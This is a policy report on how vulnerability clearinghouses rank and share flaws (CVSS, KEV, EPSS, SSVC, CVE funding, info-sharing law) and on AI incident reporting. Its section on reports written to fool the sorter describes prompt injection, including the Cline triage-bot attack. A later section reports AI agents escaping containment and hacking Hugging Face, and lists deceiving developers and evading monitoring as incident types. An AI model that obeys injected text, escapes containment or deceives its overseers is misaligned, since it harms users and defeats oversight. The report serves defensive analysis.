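impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × network × conditions × account × user

*C*, *I* and *A* measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is at most 0.56. When all three are at that maximum, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. An attack over the internet that needs no special conditions, account or help adds 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker must already have access to the machine, the first 0.85 becomes 0.55 and the score drops to 8.4.

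The published CVSS score usually doesn't reflect how many people use the program or whether anyone is likely to attack it, though organizations can adjust the score for such things. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) found that fixing flaws with high CVSS scores reduced attacks no more than fixing flaws chosen at random. Scores also depend on who assigns them, and even the same person may score a flaw differently later. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023), 59 people rescored flaws they had scored some months before, and 68% gave different severity ratings.

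#### KEV

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA started it in November 2021 and required federal civilian agencies to fix each entry by a set deadline. A listed flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy. At the start of 2026, the catalog held roughly 1,500 flaws, less than 0.5% of the CVE list.

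CISA's KEV catalog lists only flaws that attackers have already exploited, so it cannot warn the first victims. It also depends on someone noticing and reporting the attacks, which favors widespread attacks over quiet ones. But organizations do seem to respond to the list. The security-rating company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws, compared with 621 days for others. Some of that difference would exist without the list, because exploited flaws get more publicity.

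#### EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST updates the estimates daily using a machine-learning model trained on public information about each flaw, such as its description and any published exploit code, and on records of past attacks from security companies' sensors.

FIRST compared EPSS with CVSS on about 139,000 published flaws, using the attacks its partners detected during a month in late 2023.

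| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixes that went to attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule took about a twentieth of the work but missed more than a third of the attacked flaws. The test probably makes EPSS look somewhat better than it is, because attackers were already using many of the flaws they use in a given month, and continued attacks are easier to predict than new ones. The test also counts an attack that the sensors never detected as no attack.

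#### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), proposed in 2019 by researchers at CERT/CC's parent institute, gives an instruction instead of a numerical score. An analyst reaches the instruction by answering a few questions in order. In CISA's version, the analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and how much the affected system matters to the organization's work and to public welfare. Depending on the answers, the instruction is "track", "track*" (watch more closely), "attend" or "act".

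Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) has a separate version for coordinators like CERT/CC. They use it to assess, among other things, whether the report is credible, whether the finder has contacted the supplier, how many suppliers the flaw affects and whether it threatens public safety. The coordinator then declines the case, tracks it or coordinates a response. This fits a hub's work better than a severity score does, since a flaw with a score of 10 may need no coordinator if one capable vendor owns the code.

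But SSVC doesn't order the cases within a category. If 40 reports end at "coordinate" and the staff can handle 20, they need another rule to choose which 20. SSVC also isn't designed to forecast attacks, so its accuracy is hard to test. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski et al., 2025) compared SSVC, CVSS, EPSS and Microsoft's exploitability index on 600 flaws that Microsoft had patched, and found that the four systems ranked them very differently.

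EPSS and KEV, the two systems with the best link to real attacks, both work from published flaws with CVE numbers, but most of the flaws a hub holds are unpublished. These systems are therefore the least useful to Gold Eagle or Athena until the embargo ends. They can help a hospital choose which patches to install first, but the hub itself has to rely on severity, an SSVC-style tree or its own judgment.

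### What the national database stopped doing

NIST made a similar choice for its National Vulnerability Database in April 2026. Its staff had aimed to add severity and product data to every CVE record, but NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April they would add details only to flaws that meet certain criteria. Flaws listed in the KEV catalog and flaws in software the government defines as critical get priority. The others still appear in the database, marked "Lowest Priority".

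The staff of NIST's National Vulnerability Database had been falling behind since early 2024. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The team analyzed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog kept growing. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said in a talk (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). NIST moved all backlogged flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. By August, new flaws were arriving about three times as fast as the staff had analyzed them in 2025.

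NIST had to choose, and starting with flaws used in known attacks is sensible, but it disadvantages people who run unusual software. A scanning tool that relies on the database's product lists will not flag a flaw that has no list, so a clinic with an obscure imaging program may never learn that it needs a patch. NIST invites users to e-mail requests for particular flaws, but the clinic would have to know about the flaw to ask. Gaps in the database can also weaken EPSS predictions, which have used its product and severity data.

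NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to flaws that arrive with one. The remaining score often comes from the company that made the product, which has an incentive to rate the flaw as less severe. In 2023 Jacob Baines of VulnCheck compared scores for about 25,000 flaws that had one from the database and one from another source, usually the vendor, and found that more than half differed. Without the second score, nobody can see such disagreements. In August NIST asked for ideas on modernizing the database. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* describes one response, which proposes four structural changes.

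### One queue, two rankings

Suppose a hub receives 100 real flaws a week and the people who write fixes can handle 20. The flaws fall into three groups. Those in the servers of large companies are severe, but few attackers can exploit them. Those in office programs have a lower severity score because a user must open a file, but criminals like them because small firms open many files. The chances of attack given below are invented, with an average of about 1.4 in 100 to match the rate that VulnCheck counted.

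| Flaws in | Reports a week | Severity score | Chance of attack | Left unfixed, highest severity first | Left unfixed, likeliest attack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies' servers | 25 | 9.8 | 1% | 5 | 20 |
| Small firms' office programs | 15 | 7.8 | 6% | 15 | 0 |
| Everything else | 60 | 5.0 | 0.4% | 60 | 60 |

If the hub sorts by severity, all 20 fixes go to server flaws and none to the small firms' flaws. Attackers would then use about 5 × 1% + 15 × 6% + 60 × 0.4% = 1.19 of the week's unfixed flaws. If it sorts by likelihood, all the small firms' flaws are fixed, 20 server flaws stay open, and the figure falls to 20 × 1% + 60 × 0.4% = 0.44.

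Ranking flaws by how likely they are to be attacked seems the better rule if all attacks do equal harm. An office-program flaw is six times as likely to be attacked as a server flaw, so fixing server flaws first is right if an attack on a large company's server does more than six times the damage. That could easily be true for a payment network's server and false for one that runs a shop's website. None of the four systems measures harm in a way that allows this comparison. SSVC comes closest because it considers public welfare, but it rates the effect only as "minimal" or "material".

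The 60 other flaws each week go unfixed under both rules. If nothing changes, 3,120 of them will be waiting after a year, and if each has a 0.4% chance of being exploited, attackers would use about 12. A hub that publishes after a fixed deadline increases the risk, because it describes to the public flaws that nobody has started to fix. The likely victims are users of old or obscure products whose makers have few staff.

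### Errors in automatic sorting

A model that rates its own findings will often rank the wrong ones as most urgent. By May 2026, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Anthropic's model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that rating for 62.4% of the findings, judged about 28% to be real but less serious, and found about 9% to be false alarms. A hub that relied on the model's ratings would have given more than a third of its most urgent places to findings that didn't belong there.

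In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders couldn't check data like these, because Anthropic asked the public to trust it without releasing the details. The public ledger that Garrity later used for his comparison answers part of that complaint, but a maintainer still has to answer some questions. A flaw may sit in code that an attacker can never reach or, as VulnCheck notes, lie outside what the project promises to protect. A model that sees only the source code can't always tell how people use the program.

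Reviewers waste time on flaws that a model overrates, and they may miss a dangerous flaw that it underrates because the report sits near the bottom of a long list. They tend to check the findings marked urgent, so they often see overrated flaws but rarely see underrated ones. A hub can't know how many flaws it has underrated unless it samples its low-priority reports.

### Reports written to fool the sorter

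A model that reads reports from strangers can mistake part of their text for instructions, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. In 2025 journalists at Nikkei found hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favorable opinion in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. Someone could use the same trick on a clearinghouse to move a report up the queue, or to have a genuine report about a flaw they are exploiting marked as a duplicate.

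The damage can go beyond the ranking if the model has access to other systems. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that the AI tool that sorted problem reports for Cline, a popular programming assistant, would follow instructions placed in a report's title. An attacker could use this to reach the project's publishing keys. Days later someone published an unauthorized version of Cline that installed other, non-malicious software on users' machines, and about 4,000 people downloaded it before the project withdrew it. A hub's sorting model needs to search every stored report to find duplicates, so a similar mistake there could expose other people's reports. No such attack on a vulnerability hub is publicly known, and neither Treasury nor CISA has described how Gold Eagle guards against one.

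Finders and vendors can also skew a ranking simply by misstating how serious a flaw is. A finder who wants money or attention has a reason to overstate it, and a vendor has a reason to understate it. Automatic sorting makes this easier in one respect, because a person can rewrite a report and test it on a similar model until it gets the rating they want.

### Floods

The developers of curl have lost time to worthless reports. They began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019, and paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed flaws. Then people began using AI to produce plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports used to be real, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours.

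Three people each spend an hour on a report. When 15% of reports are real, the team spends about 20 hours for each real flaw, and at 5% it spends 60. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for bad reports. Better models may produce more accurate reports. One of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl was real, which is a much better rate than one in twenty, though five findings are very few.

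Automatic checking helps less than its accuracy suggests when a hub is flooded with worthless reports. Suppose the hub's filter passes 90% of real reports and 10% of worthless ones. Out of 100 reports, 20 of them real, it passes 18 real ones and 8 worthless ones. If people then send 900 more worthless reports, the filter passes 90 of those too, so reviewers have to read 116 reports instead of 26 to find the same 18 real ones. In both cases the filter also discards 2 real reports, and the people who sent them may assume that the hub is dealing with the flaws.

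Someone who wanted to delay a particular fix could deliberately flood the central body with false reports, and the flood would look much like an accidental one. The body could review reports from known reporters first, but this favors the large companies that already get early access and delays newcomers, including unknown researchers who find serious flaws. It could also require a working proof of concept with every report. Nobody can provide one for a fabricated flaw, but storing these proofs makes the body's database more valuable to a thief.

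## When money, law or members' trust runs out

A flood of false reports slows a hub down, but a hub can stop working if its sponsor doesn't renew its contract, the law that protects its members expires, or its members share less and less information. American hubs have faced all of these problems since 2020, and Gold Eagle depends on some of the same agencies, laws and companies.

### What a stopped hub breaks

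Nearly everyone who handles a published flaw identifies it by its CVE number. Software makers print the number in their advisories, and administrators use it to check what they have patched. Scanning tools, KEV and EPSS depend on CVE numbers. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that ENISA's European Vulnerability Database also relies on them.

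If the numbering stopped, these services would still work for old flaws but miss new ones. At the 2025 rate of 132 new records a day, a month's break would have affected about 4,000 flaws. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 new records for 2026, more than 67,000 of which had appeared by mid-September. If the forecast is right, up to 270 a day will appear over the rest of the year, or about 8,000 in a month. The loss would be smaller at first because some organizations that assign numbers hold a few in reserve.

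Closing a clearinghouse for unpublished flaws would leave its cases unfinished. Vendors waiting for it to set a disclosure date would have to find each other, and finders could publish when their deadlines passed, whether or not every vendor had a fix. Reports of unfixed flaws would still be on the clearinghouse's computers, with fewer people to guard them. Treasury and CISA do not appear to have published a plan for Gold Eagle's reports if the program ends.

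Even a short closure can do lasting harm. Suppose a hub receives 1,000 real flaws a week, its staff can handle 1,100, and it closes for six weeks. When it reopens, 6,000 flaws are waiting, and the staff can reduce that number by only 100 a week:

weeks to recover = weeks closed × weekly intake ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly intake) = 6 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 60

If the staff could handle 1,500 a week, they would recover in 12 weeks. A hub that is barely keeping up therefore has little capacity to recover from an interruption. NIST's staff never cleared the backlog that began to build in 2024.

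### The contract behind the CVE list

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract to run the CVE list would expire the next day. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, wrote that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. MITRE said the website would stay up but would add no new flaws after 16 April (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). That night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025), but only for 11 months (The Stack, *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*).

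CISA disputes that money was the problem. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, calls it "a contract administration issue" that the agency resolved before the contract lapsed. Another CISA official later blamed a broad internal review of contracts. This may well be true, since officials were reviewing contracts across the government that spring. But it isn't very reassuring that a worldwide service with money in the budget could come within hours of stopping because paperwork was unsigned.

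The 11 months were due to end in March 2026. At its January meeting, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was no "funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond it. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Board member Pete Allor understood that CVE now had protected funding and no longer competed for leftover money in CISA's budget. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the program was fully funded.

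The terms of MITRE's contract for the CVE Program are secret, even from the board. One board member has asked at several meetings to see the contract, but MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. A person close to the program called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Users of the list have good reason to think it is safe for now, but they don't know when the contract ends or what could end it early. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* describes how CISA appeared to assert control over the program in 2025 while others proposed to support or replace it.

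CISA is still the only federal sponsor of CVE. In 2026 two House Democrats, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed writing CVE into federal law and letting a 15-member board that included foreign governments set its policies. The House Rules Committee did not select the proposal for a vote. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office at CISA helped oversee CVE, welcomed legal recognition but feared that detailed rules would make the program hard to adapt to AI. Legal recognition would make CVE harder to end quietly, but Congress would still have to fund it every year.

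The CVE list can also become less useful even if its funding continues. According to Tom Alrich, who works on product identifiers, a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Scanning tools can miss these flaws even though they have CVE numbers. CISA published a plan for better records in September 2026.

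### Backups for a public list

The 2025 scare prompted several alternatives:

- Allor and others founded the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to reduce the program's dependence on one government. After the new contract, it began to reconsider its next steps.
- Luxembourg's computer incident response center launched a decentralized system in which organizations can issue numbers without a central authority.
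- ENISA opened its own database. In November 2025 it also became a CVE "root", which means that it supervises a group of the organizations that assign numbers. It wants to reach the same level as CISA and MITRE.
- VulnCheck reserved 1,000 CVE numbers to hand out if the system stopped. At the 2025 rate, that would have lasted about a week.

In *CVE program averts swift end*, Brian Behlendorf (2025), a longtime open-source developer, argues that important infrastructure needs redundancy. He compares this to RAID, which spreads data over several disks so that the data survive if one fails. The argument is strong for CVE because its list is public, so another copy gives thieves nothing new. Keeping four full copies of a private hub's unfixed flaws would also make the hub more reliable, but in the earlier example it would raise the chance of a theft from 5% to 18.5%.

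Extra numbering systems for vulnerabilities bring back the confusion that CVE was created to end. CSO Online reports discussions in Europe about changing the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of a CVE number. If some advisories used one number and some the other, every scanning tool would need a table to match them, and errors in the table would hide flaws. ENISA's plan to take a bigger role within CVE avoids this problem and spreads the work of supervising the numbers, but it doesn't replace the American contract that pays MITRE.

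### Cuts at CISA

CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, roughly 1,000 people, through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. By March 2026 it had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. The White House has asked Congress for deeper cuts. Starks reports that some vulnerability experts have questioned whether another organization should take over CVE.

CISA nonetheless keeps taking on more vulnerability work, through VINCE-NT and Gold Eagle. In October 2026, news broke that Cerkovnik, its vulnerability response chief, was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Finders and vendors often share secrets with a coordinator because they know the person they are dealing with, so a departure can harm a program, though it needn't.

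CISA also has an uncertain place in the government's AI policy. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the agency was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with the operators of critical infrastructure. CISA may still have a role behind the scenes, but if officials outside the agency set priorities for companies that it normally deals with, those companies may not know whom to tell about a flaw.

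States and localities lost more when the federal government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warned more than 18,000 state and local bodies, including schools and public utilities, about attacks. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security ran MS-ISAC largely with federal money, so most members paid nothing. CISA cut about $10 million from the nonprofit's funding in March 2025 and let the agreement that supported MS-ISAC end on 30 September. The nonprofit then began charging members fees.

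CISA said it would help local governments directly with grants and free services. That could work for a large city, but small counties may not have anyone to apply for a grant or act on the results of a scan. Bob Costello wanted Gold Eagle to warn these organizations because they belong to no private coalition. When a free hub starts charging, the poorest members are likely to leave first, and the hub loses their reports.

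### The law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired the same day MS-ISAC's federal agreement ended. The law shares the initials CISA with the agency, which Congress created three years later.

The 2015 act lets companies share signs of attacks, defensive measures and details of security flaws with the government and each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that follow the rules, which include removing personal information, can't be sued for sharing or held liable under antitrust law for cooperating with competitors. Their reports are exempt from public-records laws, and regulators can't use a report to punish the lawful activities of the company that sent it.

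Congress has since kept the law going in short stretches, with two gaps.

| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| October to mid-November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |
| A few days around 1 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a longer spending law |
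| October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest extension. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, want a long-term renewal. As of 5 December, six days before the extension was due to end, there was no report that Congress had passed one.

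Under the act's terms, its protections and its limits on government use continue after a lapse for information shared while it was in force. But a bank that reported a flaw to the government during a gap couldn't rely on the act for protection from a lawsuit. The act's limits on government use also wouldn't apply to that report, which matters if the NSA could see it.

#### The dispute in the Senate

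Most of those involved want to renew the law. Senior Trump administration officials have asked for a simple extension, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for one with some changes. But Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is holding up renewal. He wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He objects to the agency's work on disinformation under President Joe Biden, whose administration denied that the work infringed on free speech.

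The Record points out that the sharing law and the agency are not directly linked. The law doesn't authorize anyone to moderate posts, so renewing it unchanged would not expand the powers that worry Paul. His amendment may have merit, but it is a separate question, and he has used as leverage a law that others need.

In October 2025 the Senate passed its annual defense bill without renewing the information-sharing law (Friedman, 2025, *Senate passes fiscal 2026 NDAA without reauthorization of major info-sharing law*). Supporters are trying again with the next defense bill. The House version includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension, arguing that AI had shortened the time between finding a flaw and attacking it (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of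 information sharing law*).

The odds of an extension may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses the committee chair. Maggie Hassan, one of the committee's senior Democrats, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. Until then, Gold Eagle has to ask companies to join under a law that may expire within days.

#### How much the law matters

Michael Daniel, who ran the equities process under Obama, now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the law's original term ended, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, but it makes sense, because a company deciding whether to join a new hub has only its lawyers' advice to rely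 on, without the contracts, habits and personal contacts of companies that have exchanged information for ten years.

Researchers at Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project think Congress shouldn't renew the law. They argue that the antitrust risk is a myth, because federal antitrust agencies have long said that proper sharing of threat information is legal. The agencies' position is reassuring, but it doesn't bind private companies or state attorneys general, who can also bring antitrust cases. The group's better argument is that companies shared little through the government's main system despite ten years of legal protection.

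### The government's automated feed

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system, or AIS, was meant to spread warnings in seconds. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to the government's. When someone reports an indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, the system sends it to all participants, whose security software can block the address. The program cost participants little, and the 2015 law fully protected it until the law first lapsed.

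Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak. By 2024, 18 federal and 87 other organizations remained, which implies a peak of about 300. That year, one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, so its departure would have removed most of both.

The total number of indicators rose in 2024, which on its own would have misleadingly suggested that the system was recovering. An earlier drop also shows the weakness of judging the system by volume. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of shared indicators had fallen 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

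The Internet Governance Project blames much of the decline on the feed's poor quality. A hospital that receives an address without an explanation doesn't learn who is using it, how reliable the report is or whether blocking it will cut off something the hospital needs. Many recipients ignored the feed, and people who get little from a hub have little reason to contribute.

The group goes too far in concluding that Gold Eagle is a mistake for the same reasons, because a list of suspicious addresses is a different product from a checked report that reaches the one vendor able to write a fix. But the history of AIS suggests that Gold Eagle should publish how many organizations contribute and how much comes from the largest, since the total number of reports could hide a similar collapse.

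### Why companies hold back

ISACs face the problem even when their warnings are good. In a made-up example, an ISAC has 51 members, and each has one useful report a year. Sending a report costs the member $5,000 in staff time, legal review and risk, and saves each of the other 50 members $1,000.

| What the others do | A member that shares gains | A member that stays silent gains |
|---|---|---|
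| All 50 share | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| None share | −$5,000 | $0 |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the others do, but if all stay silent, each loses $45,000. Economists call this free riding. An ISAC could make reporting worth the $5,000 by expelling silent members, but its staff would have to know whether a member was hiding an attack or hadn't had one.

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found in 2003 that sharing security information can lower the cost of security for everyone, but that companies will share too little without additional incentives. Companies may also spend less on their own defenses when they can rely on what others find.

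Rivalry doesn't necessarily make this worse. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found in a 2005 model that sharing was more valuable in industries where companies competed more closely. Both papers are theoretical, so they show which incentives matter but don't measure how companies behave. A real company also worries that a competitor will tell the company's customers about a breach.

Fear of regulators also discourages sharing, especially when the government owns the hub. A national bank that reported a flaw to Gold Eagle would be revealing a weakness to the department that oversees it. The 2015 act offers some protection, but a bank examiner who has heard of a problem can't easily disregard it.

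### The banks' own hub

The Financial Services ISAC, or FS-ISAC, has lasted since 1999 and has thousands of members in dozens of countries. It had a slow start, and in 2003 Treasury paid about $2 million to help rebuild it. Since then its members have mostly paid for it, with larger institutions paying more.

The members face similar attackers, so a warning from one bank is often useful to the others. When attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks exchanged details through the ISAC while the attacks were under way. A feed of addresses from every industry would have helped them much less.

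FS-ISAC also survived a security failure in 2018, when someone tricked an employee into giving up a password and used the account to send fraudulent messages to members. Some members reported the messages, and the center told the rest what had happened. The intruder didn't reach a large store of unfixed flaws, so the incident tested members' trust less than a theft from Gold Eagle would.

These differences help explain why FS-ISAC has lasted while AIS shrank and MS-ISAC lost its federal support. Losing a single government contract can't close FS-ISAC, its members share a similar problem, and their regulator doesn't run it. Banks can also afford fees that a school district can't. A hub for towns would need a subsidy to reach members that can't afford fees, and would then depend on whoever paid it.

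FS-ISAC's size is weaker evidence of trust than it looks. In 2014 federal bank regulators recommended that institutions join, so some may have joined to satisfy examiners. Charles Liu, Humayun Zafar and Yoris Au argued in a 2014 paper that the center's failure to get members to share had seriously undermined its purpose. Their paper mainly analyzed incentives, and there is no public count of how many members contribute.

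In 2016 eight of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, formed a smaller group under FS-ISAC to work more closely with each other and the government. In a group that small, members can notice when one stops contributing, and each has fewer recipients to worry about. But a bank that shares its best information only with seven others leaves thousands of smaller institutions with less information. Gold Eagle could face the same problem if companies such as Google and Microsoft exchange their most serious findings directly and send the clearinghouse the rest.

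## What changes when the reports are about AI systems

Google and Microsoft already exchange confidential reports about weaknesses in AI models, under an agreement that they and four other companies signed in 2025. Governments have begun to ask AI developers for reports too. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or shows dangerous behavior or capability. A hub for AI incidents would hold a more mixed collection than Gold Eagle does:

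- *Harmful events*, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) breaking into another company's computers.
- *Dangerous capabilities that testers find*, for example that a new model can help a beginner make a biological weapon.
- *Jailbreaks*, or ways around a model's safeguards.
- *Misbehaving models*, including ones that deceive their developers or evade monitoring without hurting anyone.
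- *Stolen weights*. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The maker of a program can nearly always fix a flaw in it. An AI developer can act on some reports about its models, but a warning about biological weapons may call for action by companies that sell made-to-order DNA, and nobody can recall stolen model weights.

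### Companies that tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how the 2025 agreement works in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The participating companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives a report may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, it can test its own model with a jailbreak reported by a rival, but presumably can't mention the jailbreak to the rival's customers.

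By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. They planned a trial with developers outside the Forum. The Forum gives no figures for how much each member contributes. The full agreement isn't public either, as a forum comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that misuses a report.

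In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a broader body, an AI-ISAC, to share information about threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Cyber Director's office. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* responded that the existing centers could do the work. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA said that officials were still discussing how to avoid duplicating what companies already had (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*).

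The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December. The White House's newer AI task force has taken up part of the subject without CISA. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

### Companies that must tell a government

California's law on the largest AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The office otherwise deals mostly with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Members of the public can report incidents too. Large developers also send the office summaries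 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*).

The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A thief who copied these reports would learn much less than one who copied CERT/CC's files, which can include working proofs of concept.

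The public learns even less. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain the reports through a records request, and companies may black out trade secrets before legislators and the governor see them. The office's first annual summary, which will leave out names, is due on 1 January 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of a report are unclear.

The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Developers have to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They have to report a model that deceives them only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

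In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their containment environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California said the hack did not meet the threshold for a report under its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody appears to have been hurt. The next month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then subpoenaed OpenAI for information as the company disclosed more incidents (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in November (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

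The Frontier Model Forum argues for precise, narrow definitions, because too many minor reports can hide the important ones. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing a finding creates a duty to report it. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in both arguments. The warning about sharing is still plausible, but the worry about too many reports seems weak when so few companies build such large models. If ten developers each reported one escape a month, California would receive 120 reports a year. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

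New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The EU's AI Act goes further in some respects. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies for breaking it was due to start a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report:

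| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious security breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the code, developers have to report stolen weights even if nobody is injured. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused. The Commission keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how well companies comply.

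### Public databases and a line to Beijing

Anyone can read the AI Incident Database, which has collected accounts of harm from AI since 2020, mostly from news stories. Editors group the stories about each event under one number, much as the CVE list gives each flaw its own number. The database had more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to search the news. These databases hold no secrets, so stealing them would reveal nothing new. But they miss whatever journalists don't hear about, including most test results and any misbehavior that a developer keeps to itself.

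The newest channel is between the US and Chinese governments. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The sentences announcing the channel do not define an incident or specify what each side must share. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, but neither government appears to have said that the channel is working.

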